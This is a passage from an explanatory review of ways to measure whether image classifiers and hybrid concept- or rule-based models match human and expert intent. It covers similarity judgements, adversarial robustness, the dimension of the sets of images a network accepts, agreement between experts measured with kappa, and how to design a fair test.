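The numbers show that an expert's rule can quickly change a particular answer. The original rule's score of 0.98 is harder to interpret. The rule is an implication, so it counts as true for any picture without a striped horse and for any picture that the network classifies as a zebra. The score is informative only if the 3,000 pictures included enough striped animals that the network might have called something else, and the paper doesn't report what the pictures contained. It also doesn't report how retraining affected accuracy on real zebras or on ImageNet's other classes. The retrained network might, for instance, no longer classify a zebra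 covered in brown dust as a zebra.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez expect their method to reduce reasoning shortcuts, but they don't test this. The rule about the quagga could produce one. Retraining could make the rule true by changing the meaning of "black and white" to include the quagga, which the network would still classify as a zebra. That evidently did not happen here, since the value of "zebra" fell. In general, though, an expert can't tell from a rule's high truth value whether the network changed its conclusion or the meaning of a concept, and would have to test the probes again on new pictures after retraining.

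The paper also summarises the researchers' earlier work on fairness, in which they used rules to make a network treat men and women in the same risk class alike. On datasets for predicting income, credit risk and reoffending, the rules improved fairness measures while classification performance stayed competitive with existing methods. Under the credit rule, if a woman in a risk class defaults, a man in the corresponding class should too, and vice versa. If the system averages truth values over each group, it can satisfy this rule by predicting the same default rate for both groups, even if it treats similar individuals differently. Whether that counts as fair depends on what the people who wrote the rule wanted, which the rule's truth value doesn't measure.

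## How can alignment with human intent be measured?

Nobody can observe an expert's intent directly, so researchers measure related things such as labels, corrections or preferences. No test is generally accepted, which makes claims of alignment hard to compare. For example, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, report that their method of using expert knowledge brought models closer to expert reasoning in two case studies, on COVID-19 incidence and ship movements. Researchers have no common scale for comparing this result with that of a bottleneck model that recognises birds.

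### Five candidate measures

The simplest measure is the share of concept values on which the model agrees with the expert's labels. High agreement suggests that the recogniser applies a concept as the expert does, at least on familiar inputs. But a high score is easy to get when most concepts are absent. A model that gets 15 of the 112 bird concepts wrong agrees with the labels 87% of the time, which Opsahl and Antun considered about as good as guessing. Researchers also use leakage and shortcut scores, because even perfect agreement isn't enough. The car that gave "red light" a value of 0.4 for pedestrians still identified every red light correctly.

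Another measure is how much more accurate the answers become when an expert corrects the predicted concept values. A large improvement shows that the task head uses the concepts as the expert expects, but it shows little about the recogniser. If the head is a correct written rule and the recogniser produces random values, correcting every concept makes all the answers right. The improvement is then larger than with a good recogniser, because there was more to correct.

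Testing a model on cases outside its training data is the measure closest to the definition of intent, which includes cases that nobody wrote down. Researchers show the model new cases, ask experts what they would want it to do, and compute how often it does that. The result depends on who chooses the cases. For example, a classifier that has learned to label anything red and octagonal as a stop sign might pass every test on signs covered in snow, stickers and Post-it notes. It would also mislabel a red octagonal shop sign, but the testers didn't think to include one.

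To measure similarity to human judgements, researchers often show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. They then check whether the model's internal representation leads to the same choice. This can show whether a model groups things as people do, but not whether it acts on them as people want. Swapping the "stop" and "go" outputs of a driving model with a perfect similarity score would leave the score unchanged but make the car stop at green lights.

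Finally, people can compare two systems' outputs and say which they prefer. A common way to summarise many such ratings is to give each system a score s such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

If people prefer A 75% of the time, for instance, the scores differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Ratings can capture wishes that are hard to write as rules, but raters judge only what they see, so they would approve of the car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and therefore stops for them.

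### Do human-like representations make a model robust?

The most studied measure is similarity to human judgements. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) defines alignment using questions of the form "is picture i more like j than like k?" The alignment between a person and a model is the share of these questions on which they agree, so guessing gives 50%.

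Their theory imagines a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering such questions. If the student's representation reverses a share ε of the answers, each answer carries only

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. At 90% agreement, C is about 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned student. At 60% agreement it needs about 34 times as many, and at 50% the answers are useless. Below 50% they become useful again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation, in which models with very high or very low alignment learn best from a few examples.

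Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The relation between a model's agreement with these judgements and its ability to learn from few examples was U-shaped, as predicted. They also tested the models on three collections of difficult pictures. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that most classifiers get wrong, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. The table groups models by how strongly their similarities correlated with people's ratings.

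| Five models with | ImageNet-A: accuracy | ImageNet-R: accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the highest alignment | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| alignment closest to the average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| the lowest alignment | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

In the table, the most aligned models did best, but the middle group did worst on all three collections. Two other alignment measures gave the same order. The middle models may have done worst partly because they were weaker in general, since alignment also had a weak U-shaped relation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted for that accuracy across all 491 models, a U-shape fitted the renditions and sketches slightly better than a straight line, but a straight line fitted ImageNet-A better.

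The results also match the theory less closely than they appear to. The theory puts the worst point at 50% agreement, but the researchers measured how far each model was from the average alignment of the 491 models, which may not be 50%.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths prove that robustness to adversarial examples should increase monotonically with alignment. They define an adversarial example as the object on which the teacher and the student disagree most about similarities, and show that a more aligned student disagrees less even there, on average. But the proof treats disagreements as random, with the same rate ε for every object. Real attacks are dangerous because a model can agree with people about nearly all natural pictures and still be wrong about a few that someone has constructed. ImageNet-A can't be used to settle whether alignment protects against such attacks, since nobody designed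 its photographs to fool a particular model.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 models from the Brain-Score library against constructed attacks, using AutoAttack at strengths of up to 1/255. Brain-Score's 106 tests compare models with brain recordings and human behaviour or measure performance on engineering tasks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack. Under the stronger attacks, it had no statistically significant relation to robust accuracy, and many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness.

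Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, including two sets that measure whether a model classifies objects by shape instead of texture. This fits the experiment with squares and disks, where the network failed because it had learned texture. The "human-like" property that matters for robustness may therefore be quite specific, and an average over many tests can hide it.

Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven models whose first layers imitate the brain's primary visual cortex. AutoAttack could not run on these models because they altered or masked the gradient, so earlier reports may have overstated their robustness.

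### Training a model on human similarity judgements

The models in these comparisons differed in size, architecture and training data as well as in alignment. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) instead changed the alignment of existing models and compared each model before and after the change.

The starting data were 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. A linear transformation was fitted to the representation of SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, so that its similarities reproduced people's choices and their uncertainty. This raised SigLIP's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. No model can exceed about 66.7%, because people's answers are inconsistent. The adjusted network was then used as a teacher to label ten million new triplets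 of ImageNet photographs.

For each triplet, the teacher turns the three pairwise similarities into probabilities. If they are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities that each pair is the most similar are

e² : e¹ : e⁰ ≈ 67% : 24% : 9%

The other models learned to reproduce these probabilities, so they also learned which choices people find difficult. To test them, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet.

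| Pictures in the triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The human figure is how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others. Some models scored higher because they were trained on average judgements and so lack individual quirks, not because they understand people better than people do. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three pictures. Two random people agree 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, while a model that always picks the most popular picture agrees with a random person 60% of the time. That model would score well even if the expert whose intent mattered were in the 30%.

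With this training, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset when the models learned new classes from one example each. Every model also improved on tests with shifted data and on ImageNet-A, where the gain was up to 9.5 percentage points. Because the same models improved after the training, this is better evidence that human judgements help models generalise than a correlation would be. But like the tests by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, it concerns unusual natural images rather than deliberate attacks.

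It is also unclear how much these judgements reveal about intent, because people made them without a task in mind. Given a stop sign, a yield sign and a red octagonal shop sign, someone judging by appearance would pick the yield sign as the odd one out, but a driver would pick the shop sign. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for the context of a judgement, that people and cultures may differ, and that matching flawed human judgement perfectly may not be desirable.

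A similarity score can also leave most of a network unexamined. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that reducing a network to fewer than ten dimensions had little effect on its similarity to brain recordings. The removed dimensions could still affect the network's answers. The choice of layer matters too. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that the layer that best matched human behaviour varied markedly between networks. It was the last layer in the convolutional networks but a middle layer in transformers trained on images and text. *MAME*, a study of how people and networks perceive altered images, found a good match for high-level features but not for low-level processing, where small pixel perturbations enter.

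### Measuring everything a network accepts

People's judgements of natural pictures cover only a tiny part of what a network might receive. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed looking at all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a class c such as "cat", they define this set as

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c. The set can include photographs of cats, but also patterns that no person would recognise.

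To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat". They stop when the probability passes 0.9. After doing this from many starting points, they estimate how many dimensions the resulting images occupy. One estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λⱼ of the images along their principal directions:

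(Σⱼ λⱼ)² ÷ Σⱼ λⱼ²

The ratio is 3 when three directions have equal variance. It is only 1.2 when the variances are 10, 1 and 0.1, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

The second estimate compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is 50% on a line and 0.1% in ten dimensions. When d is large, the samples are too sparse for this method, so it gives a lower bound on d. The table shows typical results for CIFAR-10, where each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.

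| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, which they call exponential misalignment. For larger images, the sets that CLIP accepted occupied over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the set for a prompt of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

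They suggest that this explains adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. In a simple geometric model, the directions missing from a d-dimensional set add (3,072 − d)/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. This amounts to about 509 for a 20-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did have lower-dimensional sets. Most of the sampled images looked like noise, but some from the most robust networks resembled a horse, a dog or a deer.

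These pictures are more convincing than the dimension estimates, which rest on an uneven comparison with people. For people, Salvatore and colleagues measured only natural photographs, although people also accept drawings and noisy pictures. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a faint change to any pixel, so the full set of images that people accept must also extend in all 3,072 directions.

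The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation with robustness. If a tiny change makes a network confident, the search stops near its starting point, so the samples are still nearly random noise, which varies in every direction. The measured distances fell towards zero as the dimension rose, which fits this explanation. High dimension and low robustness could then both be signs of sensitivity to small changes, and the correlation wouldn't show that one causes the other.

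The 0.9 threshold is also a problem because robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 photographs. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore not in a robust network's own "cat" set. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant before converting them to probabilities would also change the set of images above 0.9, and perhaps its measured dimension, without changing the network's answers or robust accuracy.

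### Can robustness stand in for alignment?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't become fully robust until its sets have about as few dimensions as human concepts. Even if they are right, a robust network need not share people's concepts. In their 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues noted that the representations of robust networks seemed closer to human intuition, but treated this as unconfirmed.

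Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the idea with pictures on which two robust classifiers disagree. An algorithm adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier confidently labelled the output a lion, for example, and the other a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures using four adversarially trained classifiers and eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and each picture received ten judgements.

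Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The classifiers had to average about 50% because the two being compared always gave opposite answers, so each human choice agreed with exactly one of them. But if one of the four classifiers had shared people's categories, it would have scored well above the others, and all four scored about the same.

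A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers showed the same pictures to 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are deliberately difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. The gap still shows that even one of the most robust models available can draw the line between two categories in a different place than people do.

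A simpler reason not to use robustness as a measure of alignment with human intent is that training labels can be wrong. If a stop sign with a Post-it note is labeled as a speed limit sign, adversarial training will teach the model to keep making that mistake when the image is slightly altered.

### When two experts disagree

All these measures need a human reference, and experts often disagree. In an invented example, two radiologists, A and B, each examine the same 100 knee X-rays and record whether they see a bone spur.

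| | B: spur | B: no spur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: spur | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A: no spur | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 80 X-rays. Some of that agreement would occur even if they gave their answers at random, because both usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With A finding spurs in 35% of X-rays and B in 25%,

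p_e = 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.575

κ = (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model that always answered "no spur" would agree with B 75% of the time, almost as often as A does, but its kappa would be 0.

The disagreement also limits how closely any model can match both radiologists. On each of the 20 disputed X-rays, a model's answer agrees with exactly one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%. A model that agrees with A on 95% of the X-rays can agree with B on at most 85%. It may have learned A's habits very well, but we can't tell from the 95% figure whether those habits are what the hospital wants.

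Kappa doesn't show why the experts disagree. Suppose A counts every spur, while B ignores those under two millimetres because they don't affect treatment. Then the disagreement on many of the 15 X-rays where only A recorded a spur comes from different definitions of "bone spur", not from a mistake by either radiologist. If they settled on A's definition and B changed 12 of those answers, agreement would rise to 92% and kappa to about 0.83. A majority vote among more radiologists would hide the difference in definitions without resolving it.

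Researchers can't compute such a statistic when only one person supplies the labels, as with most of the knee X-ray concepts. For those concepts, "agreement with experts" means agreement with one radiologist, and for the bird photographs it means agreement with a majority vote.

### Missing concepts and changing intentions

Experts tend to leave out what seems obvious. A traffic engineer who lists "octagonal", "red" and "carries the word STOP" probably won't add "stands beside the road", because real stop signs do. A model could then match all three labels and still brake for a stop sign printed on the back of a lorry. Measuring agreement with the listed concepts can't detect this error, because the missing concept has no label. One remedy is to show experts unusual scenes before they see the concept list, ask what the car should do and why, and look for reasons the list doesn't cover.

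Intent can also change once people use a system. The engineers who built the ordinary car wanted it to stop at red lights, but those who reused its recogniser in an emergency vehicle did not want that vehicle to stop. Fraud analysts may change which payments they consider suspicious when criminals change their methods. A score from before such a change measures alignment with the old intent.

To detect such a change, researchers could ask the same experts to judge the same cases again after several months. Some answers will differ because people are inconsistent. Reznik and colleagues repeated 30 pictures at the end of each session to check for this. Suppose experts change 6% of their answers on the same day and 15% after three months. Inconsistency would then explain about 6 of the 15 percentage points, and the remaining 9 would suggest that the experts' intentions or definitions had changed.

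A published measure can also lose its value when developers start training models to score well on it. Muttenthaler and colleagues came close to this when they trained models on imitations of odd-one-out choices and then tested them on odd-one-out choices. They had good reason to think the improvement was real, because the models also got better at unrelated tasks. But a high odd-one-out score is now weaker evidence of alignment in any new model, which may have had the same training. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that researchers could optimise alignment directly, and Salvatore and colleagues suggest training networks to reduce the dimension of their sets. A network could meet the second target by never giving any class a probability above 0.9, which would leave the sets empty. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some test cases secret and using a different kind of measure from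 the one used in training.

### Designing a test of hybrid models

Researchers would need a reference other than the usual test labels to measure whether hybrid learning brings a model closer to human intent. A panel of experts could decide what the system should do in each test case, without seeing any model's answer. The panel should exclude the experts who chose the concepts or wrote the rules, since a hybrid model might otherwise score well by repeating those experts' oversights. Several experts should judge each case, with the option to answer "uncertain", as the teacher can in Ma and Ying's definition of robustness.

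The models would need the same controls as in a fair test of robustness. The comparison should also account for the expert's time. If labelling the concepts in a photograph takes five minutes and naming its class takes ten seconds, concept labels for 2,000 photographs take as long as class labels for 60,000. One purely data-driven model should therefore receive as many extra class labels as the expert could produce in the time spent labelling concepts. Otherwise, a better result for the hybrid model would show only that more human effort helps. Sitawarin and colleagues' results with extra photographs suggest that the model with extra class labels could be hard to beat.

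Most of the information about which of two models better matches the panel comes from cases on which the models disagree, because identical answers match the panel equally well. Suppose a hybrid and a data-driven model give different answers to 400 of 5,000 randomly chosen photographs, and the panel agrees with the hybrid on 230 and with the data-driven model on 170. If the models were equally good, we would expect about 200 each, with a standard deviation of 10, so 230 is unlikely to be chance. The hybrid's overall rate of agreement with the panel is still only 60 ÷ 5,000 = 1.2 percentage points higher.

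A random sample of photographs would include few of the strange cases that matter most for intent. Researchers could find more by using Reznik and colleagues' method to search for pictures on which the hybrid and the data-driven model confidently disagree. The experts could also propose cases that the written concepts and rules don't cover. Researchers should keep the results for these cases separate from those for the random sample, because they show where the models differ but not how often the models would differ in use.

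The panel should also judge attacked inputs, and an attack shouldn't count if the experts answer "uncertain". This matters most for large visible changes, such as stickers, which can alter what a reasonable driver would do.

In a final test, researchers could adapt each model trained for the ordinary car to the emergency vehicle, using the same small amount of expert time for each. This might mean rewriting one rule in the hybrid model and retraining the last layer of the data-driven model on new examples. A hybrid that had learned to classify pedestrians as red lights would fail this test even if it had passed every test of the original task.
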